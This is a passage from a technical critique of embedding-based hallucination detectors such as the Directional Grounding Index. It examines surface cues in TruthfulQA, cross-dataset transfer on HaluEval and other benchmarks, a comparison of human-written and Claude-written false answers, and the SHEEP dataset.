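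The wording cue is mostly negation, however, rather than the one Marín names. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592, while removing hedging lowered it only to 0.707 and removing word count only to 0.709. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Length may have mattered more in Marín's own pairs, since Evans and colleagues had tried to match lengths in theirs.

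Negation is also partly a matter of content. The questions ask about misconceptions, so "No" is often the correct reply, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that favours "No" has learned a real pattern in this benchmark, but the rule would fail on ordinary questions.

Two classifiers can get similar scores using different cues. To find out what embedding classifiers had learned, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs about misconceptions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, and the true answer was a short, direct statement. They trained logistic regressions on TruthfulQA embeddings and counted how often each preferred the true answer in these pairs. They also tested the classifiers on 131 pairs about neutral subjects, written without regard to these cues.

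| Input to the classifier | Cues reversed | Neutral subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Six surface features | 0% | 59.5% |
| BGE-large embeddings | 34.4% | 64.9% |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 embeddings | 63.4% | 64.1% |

BGE-large is a sentence encoder similar to Marín's, and the classifier built on it chose the false answer in about two thirds of the reversed pairs. This is good evidence that such a classifier relies heavily on wording. But the classifier built on BGE-Multi-Gemma2, an encoder made from a language model, did as well on the reversed pairs as on the neutral ones. Its 63.4% is above the 50% expected from guessing, since the margin of error with 131 pairs is about 8 percentage points. It must have used something besides the reversed cues, perhaps information about the misconceptions themselves, because the reversed pairs cover similar topics to TruthfulQA.

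Marín's explanation therefore probably accounts for much of the 0.731, but his regression may still have learned something about truth. Hiding the question doesn't rule this out, because many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements that a model with enough knowledge can judge on their own. Namjoo and colleagues cite a result by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained only on the answer options, chose correctly 83% of the time on the two-option version. Both style and knowledge may have contributed to that accuracy.

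A length-matched test would help separate the two. Marín could keep only pairs whose answers differ in length by at most 20%, the rule he uses for his later dataset, then retrain the regression and test it on held-out questions. He would also need to train it on a random subset of the same size, because classifiers usually do worse with fewer examples. If the matched score fell much further than the random one, length was an important cue. If the matched score did not fall, that would rule out length but not negation.

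A better test would also match negation and hedging. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 pairs on which their six features score only 0.528. If an embedding regression trained and tested on those pairs still scored near 0.73, the six features could not explain its performance. A score near 0.53 would support Marín's account, extended to include negation.

### Types defined by position

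Marín defines confabulations as errors outside the plausibility region and same-frame errors as errors inside it. A detector that measures position in embedding space should therefore detect confabulations more easily, almost by definition. Its failure to detect an error can also become the reason to call that error same-frame. Better data alone would not fix this problem with the taxonomy.

In one of Marín's own examples, a person asked about a Roth IRA, a type of US retirement account, invents a flat 15% withdrawal tax and mandatory distributions at 65. Marín describes the answer as a confabulation, but he also says that it lies close to the grounded answer because all its vocabulary is financial. That would put it inside the plausibility region and make it a same-frame error. The answer could therefore fit the theory either way, as a detected confabulation if DGI flagged it or as a same-frame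 error that DGI was bound to miss if it passed.

Similarly, DGI does worse than NLI on a set of biographies written by GPT-3. Marín attributes this to a mixture of the two types of error and says the taxonomy predicts the overall pattern. He may be right about the mixture, but he doesn't report sorting the errors by type before the test, so the result could hardly have counted against his explanation.

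The definitions also don't specify how to draw the region's boundary for a new question. The boundary depends on the encoder, so the same false answer could count as a confabulation under one encoder and a same-frame error under another.

The taxonomy could be tested if people sorted the errors from the text alone, before anyone computed an embedding. They might sort them by whether the false answer introduces a term, institution or mechanism from outside the subject. If the taxonomy is right, DGI should catch the false answers that do and miss those that don't.

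### An impossibility claim without a proof

Marín calls the claim about same-frame errors a working hypothesis and says it has yet to be formally proved for arbitrary encoders. In his conclusion, however, he makes the stronger claim that a detector based on the angles between such embeddings "cannot, in principle" catch these errors.

The argument from training does not establish this, because two answers can lie close together and still differ in a small, consistent way that a classifier can learn. Shared context is also related to truth. A training set of real questions and their answers probably pairs the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" more often than with "Sydney", and training an encoder on those pairs would pull the correct answer closer to the question. On popular misconceptions, the same process could favour the false answer, which may partly explain the cosine's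 0.365.

A narrower argument would be enough to explain why DGI should do badly on same-frame errors. The index uses one mean direction for every question, so it can only detect a difference between true and false answers that recurs across questions. The change from "Canberra" to "Sydney" has no obvious direction in common with the change from Highway 60 to Highway 70, and "Sydney" is the correct answer when the question is about Australia's largest city. Differences like these should mostly cancel out when averaged over many questions, however far apart the individual answers lie. A classifier that has learned which city is the capital might still detect the error.

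## Applying the index to datasets it was not fitted on

A company with no verified answers of its own would have to use a mean direction fitted on someone else's data. That works only if true and false answers differ in the same way across datasets. Marín tests this with transfer matrices, in which each row is a dataset used to fit the direction and each column is a dataset used to test it. The diagonal shows how well the index does on the dataset it was fitted on, and the other cells show how well it does on other datasets.

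### The matrix for HaluEval and TruthfulQA

The first matrix, published in version 1 of Marín's paper, covers TruthfulQA and the question answering and dialogue parts of HaluEval. The false answers in both HaluEval parts come from ChatGPT, which was instructed to write them.

| Direction fitted on | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogue | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
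| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

For HaluEval, the direction was fitted on 80% of the grounded answers and tested on the other 20% plus all the false answers, so leakage does not explain the score of 0.99. The TruthfulQA score of 0.76 fell to 0.579 in version 3.

The six off-diagonal scores average about 0.50, which Marín describes as a collapse to random chance, but two of them differ from chance. If he used all 10,000 pairs in each part of HaluEval, the margin of error is about ±0.01, so 0.61 is a weak but real success and 0.38 is a real reversal. Reviewers who check the lowest-ranked answers do about as well as picking at random when the score is 0.50, but worse when it is 0.38, because grounded answers then tend to rank below fabricated ones.

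Version 1 nevertheless calls the method production-ready and recommends computing the direction "from any reference set of grounded pairs". A user who computed it from dialogue replies and then used it to check short factual answers would do worse than chance.

### What the angles between directions explain

Marín attributes the failures to the three mean directions being nearly perpendicular. The cosine is −0.15 between the two parts of HaluEval, −0.11 between HaluEval questions and TruthfulQA, and 0.06 between HaluEval dialogue and TruthfulQA. The average of −0.07 corresponds to an angle of about 94 degrees. He compares this to fitting a detector on medical questions, where the steps run north, and then applying it to legal questions, where they run east.

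A right angle does not by itself imply an AUROC of 0.5, however. The average score of the new dataset's grounded answers on a borrowed direction is

average score = R × c

where c is the cosine between the two mean directions and R is the length of the new dataset's average step before rescaling. The false answers do not appear in this formula, and AUROC depends on whether they score lower than the grounded ones. Suppose the borrowed direction is (1, 0) and every grounded step in the new dataset is (0, 1), so that all grounded answers score 0. If the false steps are (−0.6, 0.8), the false answers score −0.6 and the AUROC is 1.0. If they are (0.6, 0.8), the AUROC is 0.

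The two parts of HaluEval show the same thing. The cosine between their mean directions is −0.15, but the AUROC is 0.61 when one part supplies the direction and 0.38 when the other does.

Differences in answer format could explain both results. The grounded answers to HaluEval's questions are mostly bare phrases such as "U.S. Highway 60", while its dialogue replies are sentences. False answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer than true ones. A direction fitted on bare phrases should therefore give higher scores to terse replies, which are more often true, while one fitted on sentences should favor wordier answers, which are more often false. This is also consistent with the 0.43 for the direction from TruthfulQA, where many answers are sentences too.

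Marín reports no test of this explanation, but Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) provide some support for it in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They found that word count alone has an AUROC of 0.610 on HaluEval dialogue, about the same as the direction taken from HaluEval questions.

### WikiBio, FELM and ExpertQA

Version 2 adds three datasets of errors that language models made without being told to fabricate. The form of WikiBio used here comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which introduced the sampling method of that name. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. They marked 39.9% as major inaccurate (entirely hallucinated), 33.1% as minor inaccurate (partly false but on topic), and 27.0% as accurate.

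Two annotators labelled 201 of these sentences, and the worse label was kept when they disagreed. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.595 for their agreement on three labels and 0.748 on two, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the labels are therefore debatable, which limits the score that any detector can reach.

FELM contains ChatGPT answers in which annotators marked factual errors segment by segment. For ExpertQA, specialists wrote questions from their own fields and then judged the claims in language models' answers.

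DGI's AUROC was 0.581 on WikiBio, 0.648 on FELM and 0.695 on ExpertQA, far below the 0.958 on the 142 human-written fabrications. Even on ExpertQA, the false answer got the better score in about 30% of comparisons. The NLI baseline did better than DGI on WikiBio but worse on ExpertQA.

Marín attributes the WikiBio result to a mixture of error types under one "inaccurate" label, but the original annotation has two labels for inaccurate sentences, which he could have scored separately. Those labels don't match his error types exactly, because an entirely false sentence about someone's birthplace can still be a same-frame error.

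WikiBio also suits the index poorly because it has no questions. GPT-3 wrote each passage from the prompt "This is a Wikipedia passage about" followed by a name. If the steps start from this prompt, they all start from nearly the same text, so their mean direction probably reflects how biographies are written more than whether the passages are grounded.

The transfer results for these datasets are harder to interpret than those in version 1. A direction fitted on ExpertQA scored 0.822 on FELM, and one fitted on FELM scored 0.653 on ExpertQA. Marín calls this transfer symmetric, although the two scores differ by 0.169. A direction fitted on WikiBio scored 0.200 on FELM.

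The index scores 0.648 on FELM in one table and 0.822 in another. Marín does not explain the difference, and 0.822 lies outside the 95% interval he gives for 0.648. He describes the lower score as domain-specific, which suggests that he fitted the direction on FELM's own grounded answers. If so, a direction fitted on other data did much better on FELM than one fitted on FELM itself.

This is possible, because the index averages only grounded answers and its fitting does not ensure that it separates them from false ones. But it would weaken the case for the Groundlens page's advice to calibrate on one's own data. Alternatively, the two tables may use different items or settings.

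The 0.200 still reflects a signal, since reversing the score would give 0.800, nearly as good as the direction from ExpertQA. A single trait of FELM's answers could explain both directions' results. For instance, its wrong answers may look more like encyclopedia prose and its right ones more like the replies in ExpertQA. Scoring the answers by word count and format alone would show whether a trait this simple is enough to explain the results.

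### Subject matter or dataset construction

In version 1, Marín claims that prompted fabrications are specific to a domain and human confabulations are not. Marín bases this on comparing the cross-dataset average of 0.50 with the loss of only 3.8% between finance, medicine and law, but "domain" means a whole dataset for the first figure and a subject for the second.

| | Between HaluEval and TruthfulQA | Between fields in the 142 items |
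|---|---|---|
| Subject | Many subjects in each dataset | Finance, medicine or law |
| Answer format | Phrases, dialogue replies or sentences | One format |
| Source of grounded answers | Different for each dataset | Claude |
| Source of false answers | ChatGPT or people | Human writing |
| Labelling | Different for each dataset | One protocol |

The one successful transfer was to a dataset that differed from the original only in subject. In the failed transfers, almost everything differed. The simplest interpretation is that the mean direction still works when the subject changes, but not when the answers are produced differently. This would be true whether a person or a model wrote the falsehoods.

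Transfer also failed on TruthfulQA, where the two directions taken from HaluEval scored 0.47 and 0.51. This is a particular problem for Marín's interpretation because people wrote TruthfulQA's false answers.

The angles don't support his reading either. He computes each mean direction from grounded answers, and ChatGPT wrote none of the grounded answers to HaluEval's questions. The angle between HaluEval's direction and TruthfulQA's therefore cannot reflect how ChatGPT fabricates. The direction transferred in his only test between medicine and law, so that test doesn't support his north-and-east comparison.

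In version 1, Marín acknowledges that he can't rule out real differences between subjects. In version 3, he no longer frames the question mainly in terms of subject. He proposes that a direction transfers when confabulations clearly depart from the subject, but not when the false answers show traces of prompting or mix confabulations with same-frame errors. This fits the evidence better, but he still looks for the cause in the false answers and has not varied the grounded ones.

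The labelling rule alone can also change a score greatly. Yang and colleagues labelled Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the trivia questions in TriviaQA in different ways. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.806 when the labels came from BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, but 0.538 when the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers.

The 3.8% makes the success on the 142 items look clearer than it is. The main results pool the three fields, but version 1 also gives separate values of 1.000 for finance (50 items), 0.913 for medicine (50) and 0.935 for law (42). Marín warns that these samples are too small to compare.

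Version 1 also describes the reference set in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Marín writes that he used HaluEval's grounded pairs, and that he used leave-one-out cross-validation within each field, which means fitting the direction on all of a field's items except the one being scored. If the reference pairs all came from HaluEval, there would be nothing to leave out. The 0.958 would then be a success at the kind of cross-dataset transfer that fails in the matrix, and it would count against the idea that changes in construction are what break the index. If he fitted the direction within each field, the 0.958 is not evidence of how well a direction fitted on one dataset works on another.

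### Varying one factor at a time

An experiment could separate the effect of subject from the effect of production method by using the same questions for every type of answer. The same writers would correctly answer questions from medicine, law and finance, all in one format. Researchers would then collect two false answers of similar length to each question, one from a person and one from a model told to fabricate.

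They would fit the direction on some of the grounded medical answers, then test it on the remaining medical questions and on the legal ones, once with each kind of false answer. They would then measure how much AUROC drops from medicine to law. On Marín's reading, it should drop by about 0.04 for the human answers and by much more for the model's, perhaps around 0.3. That is the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal averages in version 1. If both drops were small, prompted fabrication would not be specific to a subject.

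The index suits this design well because it is fitted only on grounded answers. The direction and the grounded test answers would be the same in both conditions, so any difference between the two drops would have to come from the false answers.

The other half of the experiment would keep the subject fixed and change how the grounded answers were made. For example, researchers could shorten the grounded medical answers to bare phrases, refit the direction and test it on the original full-sentence answers. A large drop in performance would show that changing the format is enough to make the direction transfer poorly, even with the same subject and no new falsehoods.

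An easier first check would not require anyone to write new text. HaluEval's questions cover many subjects, so Marín could fit the direction on questions about films and test it on questions about geography. If the AUROC stayed near 0.99, any differences between ChatGPT's fabrications on the two subjects would have little effect on the index's performance.

Researchers who study detectors of AI-written text already separate factors like this. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) trains a detector on text from one prompt, one model and one dataset, then changes each of the three in turn. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), one classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers scored 0.976 to 0.993 on text from five other models within the same collection of questions. Another fell to between 0.499 and 0.607 on a different collection, whichever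 model had written the text, so the change of collection caused the drop. Recognising AI-written text is a different task from recognising fabrication, but both require distinguishing a general signal from a pattern specific to one dataset.

### Other detectors on unfamiliar datasets

The criteria-probing detector of Yang and colleagues also sees only the question and answer, and it transfers better than DGI. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, it had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on each of four question-answering datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset. Yang and colleagues report that it still performed well when moved to TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) or NQ Open (search queries), and did modestly worse when moved to CoQA (conversations about a passage). On Qwen-3-8B's answers, the detector trained on CoQA beat those trained on the target datasets.

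These four datasets share an answering model, a request for concise answers and the BLEURT labelling rule. As in Marín's test across finance, medicine and law, much of the construction stayed the same when the questions changed. On Llama's answers, transfer from the other datasets was weaker for CoQA, the only dataset with a clearly different format.

A harder test used long continuations of Wikipedia articles. The detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.744, compared with 0.742 for perplexity and 0.724 for SelfCheckGPT. On TriviaQA it had scored 0.863, and its lead over perplexity had been 0.056 rather than 0.002. The lower score may partly reflect a change of labeller as well as the change of text, because DeepSeek-V3 replaced BLEURT, which could not handle the length of most passages.

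Yang and colleagues also kept the questions fixed and changed the model that answered them. On TriviaQA, a detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored between 0.789 and 0.934 across seven models, which they describe as stable. Results were less favourable on NQ Open, where a detector trained on Qwen-3-8B's answers scored 0.874 on that model but only 0.601 on Qwen-2.5-14B. A detector trained on Llama's answers reached 0.786 on Qwen-2.5-14B, so that model's errors were detectable. Which model wrote the training answers can therefore matter even for a method that works from plain text and its own knowledge.

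Probes on hidden states appear to transfer better to text written by a different model. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when tested on another's.

Changing the dataset often reduces detection performance more. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of the methods it tested did better than random on unfamiliar data, though it says some pairs of datasets might be exceptions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) may describe one. Its detector measures how hidden states respond to a perturbation. After training on TriviaQA, it averaged 0.722 on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, with scores ranging from about 0.61 for Llama to 0.852 for Mistral.

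*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) comes closest to varying subject and task separately. It fits a direction on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test and uses it to choose among answers. The direction still helped when the subject changed, raising accuracy on world history questions by 13.5 to 22.4 percentage points. When the task changed to picking the most sensible ending for a passage, on HellaSwag, the direction lowered accuracy by 11.0 to 26.7 points.

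Lee and colleagues studied the difference between the average hidden states of false and true answers, a vector better suited to predicting transfer than Marín's. They too found nearly perpendicular directions across datasets, although their probes averaged 0.952 within a dataset. Probes transferred better between datasets whose directions were closer, with a correlation of 0.86 over six pairs. This is weak evidence because they used only three datasets. The six pairs presumably count each pairing twice, once for each direction of transfer, which leaves only three different angles.

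Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination, not purely because of how the datasets were made. They base this on a comparison of directions within and between datasets. But an artifact of how a dataset was made would also be consistent within that dataset and change in the next. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need the same type of error in two differently built datasets, or two types of error in one dataset.

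## The same 212 questions answered falsely by a person and by a model

In version 3 of his paper, from May 2026, Marín compares false answers that a person and a language model gave to the same 212 questions. He changes only who invents the answers because, when the questions, answer format and writers all differ between datasets, it is hard to tell why a detector does better on one than another. A simple cosine score did about equally well on both sets of answers, and much better on HaluEval. Marín takes this as a sign that high scores on HaluEval reflect traces of the prompt that asked for false answers, but his comparison gives that explanation little support.

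### Nine domains and one writer

The questions cover nine domains, including medicine, law, finance, science and programming. Each question has a grounded answer and a false one, which a single English-speaking non-expert wrote from memory. The two answers differ in length by at most 20%. This rule removes length as a cue, which separates many pairs in other datasets, but the answers can still differ in vocabulary, negation and hedging.

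Marín acknowledges that all 212 false answers may share one writer's habits, such as a limited vocabulary or a readiness to commit to a specific invented mechanism. Six of the nine domains have fewer than 15 questions each, so the overall rates mainly describe the other three, which contain at least 128 of the 212 questions.

In February 2026 he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a second set of false answers to the same questions, with a prompt that asked for plausible ones. The grounded answers stayed the same, so any difference between the two results must come from the false answers. For comparison, he drew 500 random pairs from the question-answering part of HaluEval, which has different questions, grounded answers and false answers.

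He says he has released the dataset and the protocol, but he gives an email address for the data instead of a download link. The May release page for Groundlens links to a separate paper on the protocol, *A Methodology for Building Human Confabulated Hallucination Benchmarks*.

### Detection by cosine similarity

Marín scores each answer by the cosine similarity between it and the question, and counts the answer with the higher score in each pair as the better one. Guessing would give a paired detection rate of 50%.

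| Encoder | Person's false answers | Claude's false answers | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the sets of 212 and 1 to 3 points for HaluEval. All four encoders clearly beat guessing on both sets of 212. Each encoder detected nearly as many pairs with the person's false answers as with Claude's, a difference of only 3 to 9 out of 212, and only all-mpnet-base-v2 detected more with the person's answers.

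The person wrote only false answers, so authorship could have helped separate true answers from false ones on that set. But the rates are about as high on Claude's set, where a model wrote both the true and the false answers. Authorship therefore seems to matter little to this score.

The HaluEval rates are 15 to 26 points higher than the others. (Marín tests this difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which requires matched observations, and the HaluEval pairs have no match among the 212. The difference is so large that a more suitable test would surely find it too.)

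### How far the false answers lie from the true ones

Marín attributes the higher HaluEval rates to the distance between the true and false answers to a question, which he measures with the average cosine between them.

| Encoder | Person's false answers | Claude's false answers | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.722 | 0.858 | 0.114 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.766 | 0.888 | 0.104 |
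| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.845 | 0.918 | 0.453 |
| gte-small | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.777 |

These values can only be compared within a row, because the encoders use different parts of the scale. In every row, Claude's false answers are closest to the true ones and HaluEval's are furthest away.

The distance matters because it limits how much the two answers can differ in score. For vectors of length 1, with q for the question, g for the grounded answer and f for the false one, the difference between the two cosines is

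cos(q, g) − cos(q, f) = q · (g − f)

The grounded answer's lead in cosine can't be larger than the distance between g and f. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the average cosines in the table correspond to distances of about 0.68 for the person's false answers, 0.47 for Claude's and 1.34 for HaluEval's. The lead averaged 0.049, 0.028 and 0.414 respectively.

But distance is only part of the explanation. The lead is about 7% of the distance for the person's answers and 6% for Claude's, but 31% for HaluEval's. HaluEval's false answers are further from the true ones and also lie much more consistently on the side away from the question.

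Three of the four encoders detected more of Claude's false answers than the person's, even though Claude's were closer to the truth, so a greater distance from the truth does not guarantee a higher detection rate. The paired rate is the share of questions on which the grounded answer scores better than the false one, by any margin. The margins were smaller for Claude's false answers, but they must also have varied less from question to question.

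The HaluEval averages are strange and need checking. A cosine of 0.10 is about what all-mpnet-base-v2 tends to give two texts on unrelated subjects, but these are supposed to be two answers to the same question. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70", for example, should have a far higher cosine. The false answers also lie farther from the question than the bare phrases do, although a longer answer that repeats part of the question should lie closer to it.

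One possible cause is a mistake in the pairing, such as comparing each true answer with a false answer to some other question. That would explain both the low cosines and the true answers' large lead. This is only an inference from the published averages, but Marín could easily test it by shuffling the false answers across questions and checking whether the figures change. If they hardly changed, the HaluEval column would show only that cosine can be used to distinguish answers that belong to a question from answers that don't.

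### Templates and plain explanations

Detection on the 212 questions differed greatly between domains. Marín separates template domains, where answers fill slots in a fixed form, from declarative domains, where answers explain something in ordinary prose. Detection was 56.9% in template domains and 87.8% in declarative ones.

These percentages match 37 of 65 pairs and 129 of 147. The total, 166 of 212, equals the overall result for all-mpnet-base-v2, so the split probably comes from that encoder. With only 65 pairs, the template rate has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 68%, which includes chance.

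A template can hide an error. Suppose someone asks how to list each customer's city only once in SQL, a language for querying databases. "SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customers" is correct, while "SELECT ONCE city FROM customers" uses a keyword that doesn't exist. The two commands differ in only one word, so they should have almost the same cosine with the question.

In Marín's CRISPR example, by contrast, the description of protein folding brings in vocabulary from a neighbouring subject, which should move the answer's embedding away from the question. He calls this kind of error mechanism inversion and expects it to be easier to detect.

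Marín's Roth IRA example, a prose explanation that uses only financial vocabulary, is as hard to classify here as in his taxonomy. The 87.8% rate presumably averages over answers like this one and answers like the CRISPR one. Sorting the declarative answers by whether they use vocabulary from outside their domain would test Marín's account more directly than sorting them by domain.

He doesn't list which domains are in which group. He describes the templates as clause types, parameter patterns and function signatures, which suggests mainly programming. If so, the split largely compares code with prose. General sentence encoders were probably trained mostly on prose and may represent code poorly whether or not it follows a template. A better test would use prose with a fixed form, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the same sentence with Sydney in place of Canberra. If detection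 also fell to about 57% there, the template would be the likely cause.

Marín reports that chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups about 1.5 times in a million. That figure assumes he chose the groups before looking at the rates for each domain. Even so, a 31-point difference matters to anyone planning to use such a detector, because a company that checks generated code should not expect the rate Marín found for prose.

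### What a paired rate of 75% means for a single answer

In use, a detector usually receives only one answer to each question, so it must apply the same threshold to every question. This is harder than ranking two answers to the same question, because some questions produce high cosines whatever the answer.

Suppose one question's true answer scores 0.80 and its false answer 0.75, while another question's true answer scores 0.50 and its false answer 0.45. The true answer scores higher in both pairs, so the paired detection rate is 100%. But the second question's true answer scores lower than the first question's false answer, so the true answer scores higher in only three of the four possible comparisons and the AUROC is 0.75. Any threshold that flags the false answer at 0.75 also flags the true answer at 0.50.

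A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution, that true answers lead false ones by d on average, that two answers to the same question vary around their averages with a standard deviation of w, and that questions differ from one another with a standard deviation of b. Then

paired detection rate = Φ(d ÷ (√2 × w))

AUROC = Φ(d ÷ (√2 × √(w² + b²)))

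where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. A paired rate of 75% requires the fraction inside the first formula to be 0.674. If the spread between questions is twice the spread within them, the second formula divides this by √5, which leaves 0.302 and an AUROC of about 0.62.

| Spread between questions ÷ spread within | AUROC if the paired rate is 75% | AUROC if the paired rate is 97% |
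|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

These values are illustrative, not estimates for the 212 pairs, because Marín doesn't report either spread. But the spread between questions is probably not small. With gte-small, the average cosine for Claude's false answers was only 0.006 below that for the true ones, and changing a question's subject or wording could easily move the cosine by more than that.

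In the same model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.62 would catch about 20% of fabrications at a threshold that flags 10% of grounded answers, far below the 75% that a reader might expect from the paired rate. If 5% of a system's answers were fabricated, about 9% of the detector's alarms at that threshold would be correct.

Marín gives both measures for only one detector on these pairs, the NLI baseline. On the person's false answers, its paired detection rate was 57.5% and its AUROC was 0.536. If the spread between questions is twice the spread within them, the model predicts an AUROC of 0.53 from that paired rate. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because both scores are so close to chance that other ratios would fit almost as well.

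Marín contrasts the 57.5% with the 69–78% for cosine, which is a fair comparison because both are paired rates. Neither is comparable to the 0.958 that DGI reached on the earlier 142 items, because that is an AUROC.

A paired rate is useful in practice when a system has produced two candidate answers, one of which must be right, and the detector only has to choose between them. Most systems that need a zero-context detector don't have such a pair.

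### No score for the Directional Grounding Index

Version 3 gives neither an AUROC nor a paired rate for DGI on the 212 pairs, and it no longer reports the 0.958. The June page for Groundlens still cites that figure, a month after the version that dropped it.

Cosine depends on the length of the step from question to answer, while DGI depends on its direction. Marín's claim that cosine uses the displacement DGI is designed to measure is therefore only partly right. An answer could pass one test and fail the other, so the cosine rates do not show how well DGI would do on the same pairs.

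His explanation of the split between domains has the same weakness. He argues that false answers move nearly parallel to the mean direction of grounded answers in template domains but depart from it in declarative domains. This is a prediction about DGI, but the 56.9% and 87.8% apparently come from cosine, which does not use a mean direction.

The missing test would be easy to run. Marín could fit the mean direction on the grounded answers to four fifths of the questions, score both kinds of false answer on the remaining fifth, and repeat this until he had scored every question once. Holding out questions is important because a test with the general direction from Marín's demo might reuse the answers that determined it. That direction comes from 212 answers, and the matching number suggests that they are the grounded answers in this dataset.

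Claude's false answers would be especially useful in this test because DGI could then compare one model-written answer with another. If DGI did much better on the person's false answers than on Claude's, its score would probably depend partly on who wrote the answers. A similar AUROC on both sets would be evidence against that.

### Traces of prompting or different questions

Marín argues that if high HaluEval scores reflect traces of prompting, the 69–78% on the person's answers should be closer to what users would see. He doesn't claim that this range limits performance in deployment, because the set is small and has only one writer.

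Claude was also instructed to fabricate, so its answers are a good check on whether such prompting leaves a trace. If prompting generally left a trace that cosine could detect, the rate on Claude's set should have been close to HaluEval's. It was 73–76%, about the same as on the person's set. Claude's false answers were also closer to the true ones than the person's were, whereas a strong trace in embedding space would have made them farther away.

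Cosine has no training stage here and applies the same measurement to different pairs. It therefore can't have learned anything from HaluEval that failed to carry over, although Marín describes the lower rates as a failure of HaluEval results to transfer.

The explanation could still hold in a narrower form. The ChatGPT of 2023 may have left traces that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model given a different prompt, did not. But those traces would then be specific to one model and one prompt, and would be weak evidence about prompted fabrication in general.

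Question type accounts for some of the difference, even if fabrication leaves no trace in the text. HaluEval's questions are about people, places and works, not code. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the HaluEval rate is 19 points above the person's overall rate but only 9 points above the person's rate in declarative domains. Leaving out the template questions therefore removes about half of the gap, provided that the split by domain was computed with this encoder.

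Answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. The 212 pairs have true and false answers of similar length, while HaluEval compares bare phrases with longer text. If there was a mistake in the HaluEval pairing, it could explain nearly all of the remaining difference.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) argue in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM–Human Interactions* that benchmarks with deliberately induced hallucinations or simulated conversations fail to capture the characteristics of hallucinations in real use. They may well be right, but this doesn't identify the cause of HaluEval's high cosine rates, because both sets of false answers to the 212 questions were also deliberately invented.

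A more direct test would have Claude write false answers to HaluEval's questions, using the same prompt it received for the 212 questions. If the paired rate stayed near 97%, the questions or the true answers would be responsible, because ChatGPT's false answers would no longer be in the comparison. If the rate fell to about 75%, the way ChatGPT wrote its false answers would be the better explanation.

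## Human-written errors as substitutes for model errors

The person and the model in Marín's comparison both invented their false answers on purpose, so the comparison doesn't show whether human-written errors can predict how well a detector will do on errors that models make while trying to answer correctly. If they can, researchers could reuse one human-written test set instead of collecting new errors whenever a new model comes out.

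### How SHEEP collected its errors

SHEEP, a dataset from 2026, contains both kinds of error. It has 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The questions come from two older collections. One uses false premises and ambiguous images, and the other shows objects with odd properties, such as a three-legged cat.

Five vision-and-language models, which take an image as well as text, produced 18,400 of the answers. SHEEP's developers drew some of these at random and picked others with the help of one of the models, Gemma3, to get a more even mix of error types.

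People wrote the other 1,600 answers without using a language model. They had to imitate a model's style, which could include formatting marks or an opening such as "excellent question!". Each answer had to contain one type of error: an invented object, a wrong description, misread text or a wrong count. A reader had to be able to spot the error from the image alone. The writers aimed for equal shares of the four types.

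The credits list seven of the developers as writers. They seem to have written about 400 answers, machine-translated each into the other three languages, and corrected the translations where necessary. So the 1,600 items probably contain only about 400 distinct errors, and most of the texts passed through a translation model.

### Annotator agreement and the mix of errors

Three annotators marked the words that were wrong in each answer. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether an answer contained any error was 0.57 for human-written answers, 0.46 for the pre-selected model answers and 0.41 for the random ones. Agreement was lower for every model than for human-written answers, ranging from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma3.

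The likely reason is that the writers planted errors meant to be found. This makes the labels more reliable but may also make the errors easier to detect than natural ones. Even so, annotators sometimes found no error where a writer had planted one, and often disagreed with the writers about whether something was invented or wrongly described.

The equal shares help measure performance on each type of error, but they change the average. Suppose a detector catches 20% of miscounts and 80% of everything else. It would catch 65% of the errors if a quarter were miscounts, but 77% if only 5% were.

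Every answer in the human-written part was also meant to contain an error. Calculating an AUROC would therefore require comparing people's false answers with models' true ones, which would bring back the authorship confound. A classifier using only short sequences of characters and words could recognise the human-written answers among six sources with an F1 of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the language. Qwen3-VL's answers were about as easy to recognise.

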